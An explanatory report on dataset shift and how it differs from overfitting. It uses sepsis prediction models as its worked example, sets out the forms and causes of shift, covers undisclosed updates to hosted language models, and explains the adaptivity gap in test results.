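# Dataset shift in deployed machine-learning systems, and how it differs from generalisation error measured at validation

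## What a test on held-out data measures

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to develop a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. The system learns from examples, so its predictions depend on how closely later cases resemble them. That resemblance can weaken when a hospital replaces its laboratory software, a new virus changes who falls ill, or malware writers alter their code. Researchers distinguish dataset shift from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data and so performs poorly even on new cases of the same kind.

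Before release, developers usually test a system on stored cases kept out of its training and publish the result as an accuracy or error rate. That figure estimates how well the system would perform on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the stored ones. Under dataset shift, the cases in deployment come from a different distribution, so a published figure can be correct and still mislead readers about how well the system performs in use.

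### A model that scores patients for sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and many hospitals run software to predict it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied one such product, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Of the 227,091 hospital encounters they examined at four US health systems, 7,401 (3.3%) met the criteria for sepsis.

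In a model of this kind, the *inputs*, x, are facts in the patient's record at the moment of scoring, such as age, pulse and blood counts. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the patient goes on to develop sepsis and 0 if not. To define sepsis by a rule that a computer can apply, Wong and colleagues counted a case when a standard score of organ function worsened by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection, and they inferred the suspicion from cultures and antibiotics. So y depends partly on what doctors did, and a septic patient whom nobody tested or treated counts as a 0.

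The model is a function f that turns x into a score. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. If the hospital sounds an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the average loss is the error rate.

*Training* automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its average loss on a set of examples small. *Tuning* is making the choices that training leaves open, such as how complex the model should be or which inputs it should use. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 past admissions. Its developers might train several candidate models on 6,000 records (the training set), compare them on another 2,000 (the validation set) and run only the best one on the remaining 2,000 (the test set). They need the test set because the model that scores best in validation has usually been partly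 lucky, so its validation score overstates how well it performs. If data are scarce, they can instead use cross-validation, in which they split the data into K parts, train K times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the left-out parts.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The three-way split into training, validation and test data is not always kept in practice. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in their widely used textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*, that the accuracies they report come from validation data unless they state otherwise. Medical statisticians also use the word "validation" differently. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support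 medical decisions*, define internal validation as an independent evaluation of a model after its selection, on data from the same population, which plays no part in choosing between candidates. From here on, *validation error* has that clinical sense and means the average loss on held-out cases that played no part in training or in the choice of the model.

### Expected loss and its estimate

Let P stand for the distribution of the development data, that is, how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up in the population that supplied the hospital's stored cases. The *expected loss* of the model under P is

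R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is a random draw from P and ℓ is the loss.

For the sepsis alarm this is the error rate over an endless supply of fresh patients of the same kind. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. What the developers can compute is the average over n held-out cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(fxₙ), yₙ)].

If every held-out case is drawn from P, and the developers fixed f without looking at those cases, then each term in the sum has expected value R_P(f), and so does the average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repetitions. If the cases are also independent, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(R(1−R)/n), where R is the true error rate, and an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate covers R about 95% of the time.

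If the error measured on held-out data is 12%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points with 2,000 cases and about 4.5 with 200. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, an error rate near 50%, it takes 10,000 cases to bring two standard deviations down to one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious formula that holds exactly at any sample size instead of only approximately at large ones, gives a requirement of roughly 15,000.

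Real hospital data do not fit the independence assumption well. At the University of Michigan, one of the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the median patient received 93 scores. Neighbouring scores for one patient are based on almost the same record, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If a test set has 2,000 scores from 200 patients, ten each, and every patient's ten scores are all right or all wrong, it contains only 200 independent observations. The interval around 12% should then be plus or minus 4.5 points, but the formula with n = 2,000 gives 1.4. For a related reason, developers should keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split, so that the model is not tested on patients it was trained on.

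Test error is no longer a reliable estimate of a model's error on new cases if developers look at the test cases while choosing the model, and repeated use of one test set can gradually have the same effect. The estimate also assumes that the cases of interest come from P, the distribution that produced the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that almost every empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on an inference from low test error to good performance on future examples from the same distribution. A hospital reading the test error can easily overlook the requirement that future cases come from the same distribution.

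### Overfitting, and the several meanings of "gap"

Suppose the finished sepsis model has an error rate of 4% on its 6,000 training cases and 12% on 2,000 held-out cases. The eight-point gap comes from overfitting, which means that training adjusted the model to coincidences in the training set as well as to patterns that hold for other patients. For example, if a few septic patients in the training set happened to share an unusual but irrelevant blood value, the model may treat that value as a warning sign and be wrong about the next patient who has it. A change at the hospital can't explain the gap, because both sets come from the same population. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the interval around the 12% extends only 1.4 points each way.

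The 4% does not estimate R_P(f) in the way the 12% does, because the training cases were used to fit f. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the law of large numbers does not justify using training error to estimate expected loss, and that training error is typically lower than expected loss, sometimes by a wide margin.

A model can have a low training error and still predict no better than chance on new data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, in which random labels replaced the correct ones, so the images had no relation to their labels. A standard neural network still reached zero training loss, but it was wrong on 90% of the test images, the error rate expected from random guessing.

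Even so, a wide difference between training and held-out error is not in itself a reason to reject a model. The same textbook reports that, with the correct labels, a network with about 1.6 million parameters classified all 50,000 training images correctly and still got 89% of the test images right. A hospital choosing between the sepsis model above and a simpler one with 11% training error and 13% held-out error should, on error rate alone, lean towards the first, although the difference between its errors is four times as wide. The simpler model may be underfitting, which means that both errors are substantial and close together because the model cannot capture the pattern.

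The literature has no settled names for these quantities. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for R_P(f) itself. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) uses the term similarly and calls the difference between test and training error the "generalization gap". In *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), however, "generalization error" means that difference, and *The Method of Gaps* (2024) likewise defines it as an expected difference between performance on test and training data. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) distinguishes the true gap, expected loss minus training loss, from an "empirical" gap, test loss minus training loss. Recht and colleagues instead use "generalization gap" for the difference between the expected loss and the average loss on a new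 test set, which is due to chance and not to training.

Readers moving between these works can easily mistake a statement about chance for one about overfitting. The rest of this report uses the terms as defined below.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Average loss on the training set | 4% |
| Validation error | Average loss on held-out cases | 12% |
| Generalisation error | R_P(f), the expected loss on fresh cases from P | Unknown, probably between 10.6% and 13.4% |
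| Generalisation gap | Generalisation error minus training error | Unknown, about 8 points |
| Sampling error | Validation error minus generalisation error | Unknown, probably within 1.4 points of zero |

### Measures for a rare outcome

The error rate is convenient for explaining held-out tests, but it is a poor measure of a sepsis alarm's usefulness. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that at the University of Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm gave the wrong answer for about 18% of encounters. A rule that never sounded an alarm would have been wrong for only about 4%, but it would have missed every case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy is similarly misleading in screening for any rare condition. Medical studies therefore report other measures.

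*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The Epic model reached 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. It does not measure *calibration*, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should turn out to have sepsis. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) reports a test of a primary-care model on 440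 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The fuller of the model's two versions had an AUROC of 0.84, but sepsis was 1.5 times as common as it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues found a milder case in a model for ovarian tumours, which had an AUROC of 0.91 although there were 23% more malignant tumours than expected.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. Lower scores are better, but the scale depends on how common the outcome is. A model that assigns every patient the overall frequency p scores p(1−p), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and about 0.03 when 3.3% do. A sepsis model with a Brier score of 0.03 may therefore be little better than one that gives every patient the same probability.

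*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounds. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that concern a patient who develops sepsis. For the Epic model, at 60% sensitivity, it was between 0.13 and 0.26, so at least about three in four alarms were false. Positive predictive value changes with how common sepsis is, even when the model flags the same share of patients with sepsis and the same share of patients without it. An alarm that catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients has a positive predictive value of 20% where 4% of patients develop sepsis, and about 11% where 2% do.

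Each of these measures is estimated from a sample, and the relevant sample can be smaller than the full held-out set. At the overall rate in the Epic study, only about 65 of 2,000 held-out patients would have sepsis. Sensitivity is calculated from those 65 alone, so a sensitivity of 60% would have a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either way.

More patients would narrow that interval, provided that they came from P. Let Q be the distribution of the cases that the model receives after release. The held-out cases estimate R_P(f), but the model's error on the hospital's future patients will be R_Q(f). Zhang and colleagues state that, without strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, data from P give no reason to expect any particular result under Q. If next winter's patients come from another distribution, the 12% may not hold for them.

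## What dataset shift means, and the forms it takes

Machine-learning researchers call any difference between P and Q dataset shift. Many clinicians use the term only for a difference that has made the model perform worse. The distinction matters because some changes in the data do no harm to a model's performance, and a model can perform worse than expected for other reasons.

### The statistical definition and the clinical one

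The term comes from a book published in 2009. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, describe dataset shift as a situation where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between the training stage and the test stage. Their example is a spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the types of spam may have changed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, credit the book with the first use of the term, and Amos Storkey's opening chapter with the definition. They reduce it to a single inequality. With P for the development data and Q for the deployment data, dataset shift exists whenever

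P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).

The inequality does not depend on a model or a loss, so it holds if any combination of inputs and outcome has become more or less common, even if the change matters little or not at all to the predictions.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) brought the clinical definition of dataset shift to a wide medical readership in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that dataset shift occurs when a system "underperforms because of a mismatch" between the data it was developed on and the data it is used on after deployment. They cite a 2020 article by two members of the group, Subbaswamy and Saria.

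Suppose a hospital closes its geriatric ward, and the average age of its patients falls by ten years. P and Q now differ, so there is dataset shift in the statistical sense. But if the sepsis model already predicted the right probability at every age, its predictions are still right for the younger patients, so there is no dataset shift on the clinical definition. Storkey notes more generally that a change in the inputs alone is not a problem for a model that has captured the true relation between inputs and outcome.

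A model can also disappoint its users when the data have not changed. The supplier in the earlier example might have quoted the 4% training error, leading a hospital that sees 12% errors to suspect that its patients are unusual. Or the model may have been weak from the start. Neither case is dataset shift under either definition, because Finlayson and colleagues require the mismatch to cause the poor performance. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that its data have shifted just because the model is doing badly.

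Each definition has a practical drawback. Hospital data differ a little from month to month, and with enough patients a statistical test will detect even trivial differences, so an alarm based on the inequality alone would sound almost constantly. The clinical definition avoids this, but nobody can apply it until the outcomes are known and someone has chosen a measure of performance and worked out why performance fell, whereas a change in the inputs is visible much sooner.

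Medical papers currently use both definitions. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, a study of intensive-care records, uses the statistical one. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a review centred on ophthalmology, repeats the clinical one almost word for word but calls it "data drift". From here on, *dataset shift* means a difference between P and Q, whether or not it does harm.

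### Two ways to factor the joint distribution

The probability of seeing a certain input together with a certain outcome is a product, and there are two ways to write it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y).

Here P(x) is how common the inputs are, and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with those inputs. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) is how common the inputs are among patients with a given outcome. If the joint distribution has changed, at least one factor in each product must have changed. The standard forms of dataset shift are defined by which factor changes.

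*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The hospital sees a different mix of patients, but a given record implies the same risk as before. *Prior-probability shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes rarer or more common, but patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), so the same record now implies a different risk. In its pure form, P(x) stays the same.

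Moreno-Torres and colleagues base the choice of factorisation on cause and effect. In some problems the inputs cause the outcome, as in credit-card fraud, their example, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis the outcome usually causes the inputs, because the disease produces the symptoms. They allow covariate shift only in the first type of problem and prior-probability shift only in the second. A disease could easily spread while its symptoms stay the same, but it would be a coincidence if the symptoms became more common and the probability of disease given the symptoms did not change. Most later writers drop the restriction and keep only the equations, and many clinical models mix the two types anyway, since age helps to cause sepsis and fever results from it.

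Prior-probability shift and concept shift overlap if concept shift means any change in P(y | x). By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x), so a change in how common sepsis is will normally change the probability of sepsis for a given record. The terms are most useful if concept shift covers only the changes in P(y | x) that a change in P(y) cannot explain.

In a fourth case, P(y) stays the same and P(x | y) changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat this as concept shift in problems of the diagnosis type. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists it separately as "anti-causal features shift" and gives the example of new imaging equipment that makes the same disease look different in images.

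Both factors can also change together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that researchers usually ignored such cases because they were rarer than the others and, more importantly, because they seemed impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues say that in healthcare these joint shifts are "more common than not". Neither paper gives a count alongside its claim. For hospitals the newer claim is more plausible, because a merger or an epidemic can change who arrives, what is wrong with them and how staff record it, all within weeks. The pure forms are still useful as a vocabulary, because any joint shift can be described by how each factor changes.

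### A fever alert under each form of shift

Suppose a simple sepsis alert fires whenever a patient has a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a fever. Sepsis develops in 60 of those 200 (30%) and in 20 of the other 800 (2.5%). The alert's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, is therefore 30%. It catches 60 of the 80 septic patients, a sensitivity of 75%. It makes 140 false alarms and misses 20 cases, so it is wrong about 16% of patients. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, is 780 out of 920, or 85%.

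Covariate shift occurs if the hospital opens a ward for infectious diseases and 400 of its next 1,000 patients have a fever, but the risk of sepsis stays at 30% with fever and 2.5% without. There are then 120 septic patients with fever and 15 without. The positive predictive value is still 30%, and sensitivity rises to 89% because a larger share of septic patients has a fever. But there are 280 false alarms, and the error rate rises to 29.5%.

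For prior-probability shift, suppose that vaccination prevents many of the infections that lead to sepsis, and the frequency of sepsis falls from 8% to 4%. The 40 patients who still develop it look the same as before, so 30 of them have a fever. About 146 of the 960 other patients also have a fever, the same 15% as at baseline. Sensitivity stays at 75%, but only 30 of 176 alarms (17%) are now correct. The error rate falls slightly to 15.6%.

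Concept shift would occur if a new virus that often causes fever but seldom sepsis displaced some of the bacterial infections. There would still be 200 patients with fever, but only 10% of them would have sepsis. The alert would catch 20 of the 40 septic patients, and only one alarm in ten would be correct. Finlayson and colleagues attribute one hospital's 2020 decision to switch off its sepsis model to this kind of change.

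| | Fever, per 1,000 | Sepsis, per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 80 | 30% | 75% | 85% | 16% |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 135 | 30% | 89% | 68% | 29.5% |
| Prior-probability shift | 176 | 40 | 17% | 75% | 85% | 15.6% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 40 | 10% | 50% | 81% | 20% |

Whether performance "fell" depends on which kind of error is counted. After the covariate shift, a doctor worried about missed cases will find 15 instead of 20, but a nurse who has to respond to the alarms will find twice as many false ones. The clinical definition requires that the system underperform, so the hospital can't apply it without first deciding whose concern takes priority.

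Covariate shift can also lower the error rate while reducing sensitivity. If the share of patients with fever had halved to 100 per 1,000 instead of doubling, the alert would have raised 70 false alarms and missed between 22 and 23 cases. Its error rate would have dropped to about 9% and its sensitivity to 57%. Anyone who watched only the error rate would have thought the alert had improved.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains which measures hold steady and why. Sensitivity looks only at patients with the outcome and specificity only at patients without it, so both depend on P(x | y). The same is true of AUROC. Changing the proportion of the two groups leaves these measures alone, which is why sensitivity and specificity survive the prior-probability shift in the example. Calibration depends on P(y | x). If the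 alert displayed its risks, 30% for patients with fever and 2.5% for the rest, those numbers would remain correct under covariate shift. Under the prior-probability shift the true risks would be 17% and 1.2%, and the display would be too pessimistic for everyone.

Van Amsterdam derives advice from this that differs from usual practice. A prognostic model predicts a future event from present characteristics that help cause it, so a different mix of patients should change its AUROC but not its calibration. A hospital that finds a lower AUROC than the published one need not be concerned, but a marked change in calibration deserves investigation. For a diagnostic model, calibration should change and AUROC should not. If both measures are the same at a second hospital, its patients were most likely too similar to the original ones to test the model's robustness. Calibration is guaranteed to stay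 the same only for prognostic models that were perfectly calibrated to begin with. A model that overestimates risk in older patients and underestimates it in younger ones can appear better or worse calibrated on average when the age mix changes.

The theory follows algebraically from its assumptions, but the evidence that real models behave this way is weaker. Van Amsterdam reanalysed a registry of cardiovascular prediction models and found, as predicted, that AUROC varied more between the original study and later ones for prognostic models than for diagnostic models. However, only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies, on 11 models, concerned diagnosis.

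The example also shows that one can infer little about the type of shift from the total number of sepsis cases. The hospital sees 40 septic patients per 1,000 after the prior-probability shift, which made the disease rarer, and also after the concept shift, which changed its relation to fever. After the covariate shift sepsis is more common, at 135 per 1,000, although the disease itself has not changed. Telling the three shifts apart requires counting patients by both fever and sepsis.

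### Rival names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their survey partly because researchers used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They found dataset shift as a whole called "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", among other names. Many of these have since fallen out of use, but new ones have replaced them. Butler and colleagues report that researchers in medicine, computer science and statistics use the terms "dataset shift", "domain shift" and "distribution shift", occasionally with small differences in meaning, but prefer "data shift" themselves. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists seven other names for prior-probability shift alone.

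| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | P(x, y) | Nothing in particular | Distribution shift, domain shift, data shift, data drift |
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Population drift |
| Prior-probability shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Label shift, target shift, prior shift, class-prior change, global drift |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x), in the pure form | Concept drift, conditional shift, functional relation change |

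Authors use some of these terms inconsistently. "Concept drift" usually means a change in P(y | x), but some authors have used it for any difference between training and test data. "Domain shift" is often a synonym for dataset shift as a whole, whereas Storkey's chapter lists it as one type among several. González and colleagues observe that most writers use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably, though a few distinguish them. The term "covariate shift" dates from around 2000, and its definition also varies. A paper by Cieslak and Chawla, quoted in the survey by Moreno-Torres, Chawla and colleagues, defines it as a change in P(y | x), which other authors hold fixed. Readers may therefore need to check a paper's equation to know what it means by "robust to covariate shift".

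### When the new inputs lie outside the old range

Covariate shift and concept shift both involve comparing the old P(y | x) with the new one, which assumes that the development data included patients with inputs x. Suppose developers built a fever alert using records from a hospital for adults, and a second hospital then applied it to infants too. Because the development data included no infants, there is no old sepsis risk for feverish infants to compare with the new one.

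Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, turn this into a formal objection. Theorists commonly measure concept shift as an average over the deployment patients:

E[ |P(y = 1 | x) − Q(y = 1 | x)| ], where x is a random draw from Q.

Where Q has patients and P has none, P(y = 1 | x) can take any value between 0 and 1 without contradicting anything about P, so the average is arbitrary too. Suppose infants make up a fifth of the second hospital's patients and 30% of them have sepsis. They can add anything from 0 to 14 percentage points to the measured concept shift, depending on the risk assumed for infants under P. Collecting more records from the adult hospital doesn't help, because none of them will be for infants.

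Chen and Xia propose a replacement based on optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions at the lowest total distance. In the medical example, it would pair patients at the first hospital with the most similar available patients at the second. The distance between partners, plus a term that makes the matching unambiguous, measures the covariate shift. The average difference between partners' outcome probabilities measures the concept shift. Every partner comes from a real population, so the concept-shift measure is always defined and researchers can estimate it from samples. When the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, each patient can be matched with one who has identical inputs, and the new measure agrees with the usual one.

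The method's drawback is that it changes what "concept shift" means. Suppose that everyone at the first hospital is 60 years old with a 10% risk, and everyone at the second is 70 with a 14% risk. Pairing the patients gives a covariate shift of ten years and a concept shift of four percentage points. Yet the relationship between age and risk may be the same at both hospitals, in which case age explains the entire difference. The result also depends on how one measures the distance between two patients, and medicine has no agreed standard for this. Chen and Xia tried the method on enzymes and two image benchmarks, so its value for hospital records is still an open question.

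Their objection to the usual definition follows from what a conditional probability is, not from those experiments, and it applies only to the part of Q that lies outside P. The two ranges overlap completely if the only input is a yes-or-no one such as fever, but with hundreds of laboratory values, some new patients will almost certainly fall outside the old range. For those patients, we cannot tell from the data whether the shift is in the inputs or in the concept.

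### Where shifts come from

The three forms describe how a distribution has changed, but not why. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn against confusing forms with causes, since writers sometimes list "sample selection bias" as a form of shift when it is one of the causes. This bias arises, for example, when a bank learns about repayment only from applicants it lent to, so its training data omit everyone it turned away.

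The remedy for dataset shift depends on its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different readings at each. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

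Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of dataset shift in hospitals into three groups and provide a checklist of 14 questions. Their supplement gives the evidence for their examples.

Changes in *technology* include new measuring devices, coding systems and record software. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older blood tests for it were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so a detectable level is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. Coding systems can change abruptly. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* includes a 2020 analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults, around the time the country adopted a new edition of the international classification of diseases. The frequency of one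 in six diagnostic categories instantly rose or fell by more than 20%.

Changes in *population and setting* include new groups of patients, new kinds of clinic, new treatments, changes in how common a disease is, the seasons, and unexpected events such as a pandemic. In a 2019 study cited in the supplement, a model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. New treatments can make a model outdated even where the patients are similar. For example, older models no longer predicted the risk of heart disease accurately after many people began taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

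Changes in *behaviour* are changes in what patients and staff do. A 2016 study found that when the US authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate fell. This suggests that doctors were labelling more cases, including milder ones. Surgeons' habits can also affect an image classifier. A 2019 test of a commercial melanoma detector used photographs of the same moles with and without the ink that surgeons draw on skin, and the detector's specificity differed by up to 40%. Finlayson and colleagues also include new disease definitions and the AI system's effects on its own users in this group.

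The groups do not correspond to the three forms. Troponin tests belong to technology and statins to population and setting, but both cause concept shift because they change the risk associated with a given record. A merger with a rural practice may produce only covariate shift, or all three forms at once. Finlayson and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and its examples show that each cause can occur but not how often. The list is useful in practice because a hospital committee can find out whether the laboratory has bought new equipment long before anyone can estimate P(y | x).

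Butler and colleagues divide dataset shift differently, into changes in the population, changes in how hospitals select, treat and record patients, and changes in definitions. Grouping definitions separately is useful because they can change while the patients, equipment and care stay the same. In 2016, for example, the international criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. A sepsis model's error rate could have jumped on the day a hospital adopted the new criteria, because the meaning of y had changed.

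### When the supplier changes the model

All of these cases assume that f stays fixed while the data change, which is often untrue of models that a supplier runs on its own servers. Suppose the fever alert fires at 38 °C, and the supplier lowers the threshold to 37.5 °C without telling anyone. The hospital now gets 300 alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 200. To ward staff, this looks like an outbreak, but P and Q are identical, so there is no dataset shift under either definition.

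If f′ is the model after the update, the total change in expected loss has two parts:

R_Q(f′) − R_P(f) = [R_P(f′) − R_P(f)] + [R_Q(f′) − R_P(f′)].

The bracket that compares two models on one distribution is the effect of the update, and the one that compares one model on two distributions is the effect of dataset shift. A hospital that tracks only its overall results sees the sum of the two effects and can't tell how much each contributed.

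Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, study this problem for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They call a change silent if it materially affects the behaviour that users see and the provider does not disclose it. The provider may change the model's parameters or the system around it, such as the standing instructions it receives, the filters on its output, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. All nine providers they examined offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented a name that would stay tied to one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. A stable name is little evidence that the model has stayed the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while it replaced the underlying model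 several times. It recorded upgrades in a public changelog, so these changes were not necessarily silent, but a customer who never read the log would have had a new f without knowing.

The best evidence on how often such changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 access points to language models, from ten providers, every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to a single word or word fragment of its answer, and recorded a suspected change when these moved far outside their usual range. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points, or about 15% of them. The paper calls undisclosed changes pervasive, which is a strong word for 15%, and the changes remain suspected. Two providers replied that they could not share details, though one added that it made changes regularly. However, the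 very strict threshold may well have missed smaller changes.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This is a strict measure, since sound code fails it if the model wraps the code in formatting marks, and the models involved are long obsolete. The paper's remedy still applies to newer models. An organisation tests each new version of a hosted model before accepting it, as it would any other software component. Running a fixed set of stored cases through the service at intervals would do this for the fever alert. If the answers to identical inputs change by more than the model's ordinary randomness, a change in the patients cannot be the cause.

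Whether a change counts as a change to the model or to the data depends on what one includes in the system. For example, a hospital could use a language model to extract facts from doctors' notes and pass those facts to a separate sepsis model. If the provider updates the language model, the sepsis model receives different inputs for the same patients. This is dataset shift for the sepsis model, with a cause in the technology group, even though only the language model changed.

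### Models without a bounded development dataset

P itself is also hard to specify for a language model. The sepsis model's developers can list the admissions it learned from, but developers of a general-purpose language model train it on a large part of the public internet and much else, then adjust it with further data of several kinds. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), which deals with clinical use, contrasts the separate training and test distributions of traditional models with the general capabilities that language models acquire from large, general datasets, and argues for monitoring those capabilities.

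*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) calls it "challenging to define true out-of-distribution datasets" for language models with massive training sets. Its main controlled test therefore used a small model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduced mistakes into a chosen share of the words. In this setup the researchers know that a misspelt word is new to the model, but nobody can be confident that a discharge letter is new to a commercial chatbot.

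Opinions differ on how much of the older vocabulary applies to foundation models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the terms covariate, label and concept shift to them unchanged, and defines shift as a difference between the training and test distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) maintains that for language models shift is "not only a change in input distribution". A model may do well on a benchmark that resembles its training data and still fail when the user's goal, the form of the interaction or some unstated assumption is different. The survey's definition is mathematically correct but of little use here. The prompts from any one hospital will always differ in distribution from the whole internet, so finding a difference doesn't help predict whether the model will fail.

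Concept shift is easier to apply, since a hospital can check for it knowing only roughly when the model's training ended. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model's stored knowledge falls behind as medicine advances. If a new guideline replaces the recommended drug for a condition, the question x stays the same but the correct answer y changes. The paper's benchmark simulates changes in medical advice with clinical scenarios that language models wrote. It can therefore test whether a model copes with superseded advice, but it can't measure how often the problem would arise on a ward.

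For the other forms of shift, a hospital can ignore the training data and take P to be the distribution of the test data it relies on. If it tests a language model on 500 of its own discharge letters, the error rate it measures is an estimate for letters of that kind. When it later takes over a rural clinic, it can compare the clinic's letters with the 500 in length, language and subject matter, and test the model again if they differ. The training data may help explain why the model fails on the new letters, but the hospital doesn't need it to see that none of the 500 letters came from the clinic.

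## How dataset shift differs from overfitting

When a model does worse in use than its published test result, the data may have changed, but the test result may also have been too good to begin with. Recht and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a simple identity. Let S be the test set behind the published figure and S′ a later sample of cases. Write R̂_S and R̂_S′ for the model's average loss on each, and R_P and R_Q for its expected loss under the two distributions. Then

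R̂_S′ − R̂_S = (R_P − R̂_S) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R̂_S′ − R_Q).

R_P and R_Q cancel on the right, so the equation holds for any model and any two test sets. From left to right, the brackets are the *adaptivity gap*, the *distribution gap* and the sampling error of the new test set. Recht and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. In the equation above, a positive term makes the later result worse.

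### What makes each gap larger or smaller

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the error measured on S understates the model's true error, and it grows when developers use S to choose between models. Suppose they train 100 versions of the sepsis model, all with a true error rate of 12%, and test each on the same 2,000 records. The measured error rates will vary around 12% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and if the versions err independently, the lowest will be about 10.2%. The developers will probably publish that figure, even though the version that produced it is no more accurate than the others.

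With 20,000 records, the best version would score about 11.4%, so a larger test set shrinks the gap. The gap also shrinks if the versions make mostly the same mistakes, because their scores then differ less by chance. Testing the chosen version once on a new test set drawn from P removes the gap.

The identity has no term for training error. Overfitting the training set raises a model's R_P, but it also raises the model's loss on any held-out set, so S already reflects it. This kind of overfitting can therefore make a model perform poorly without making it perform worse than its published result.

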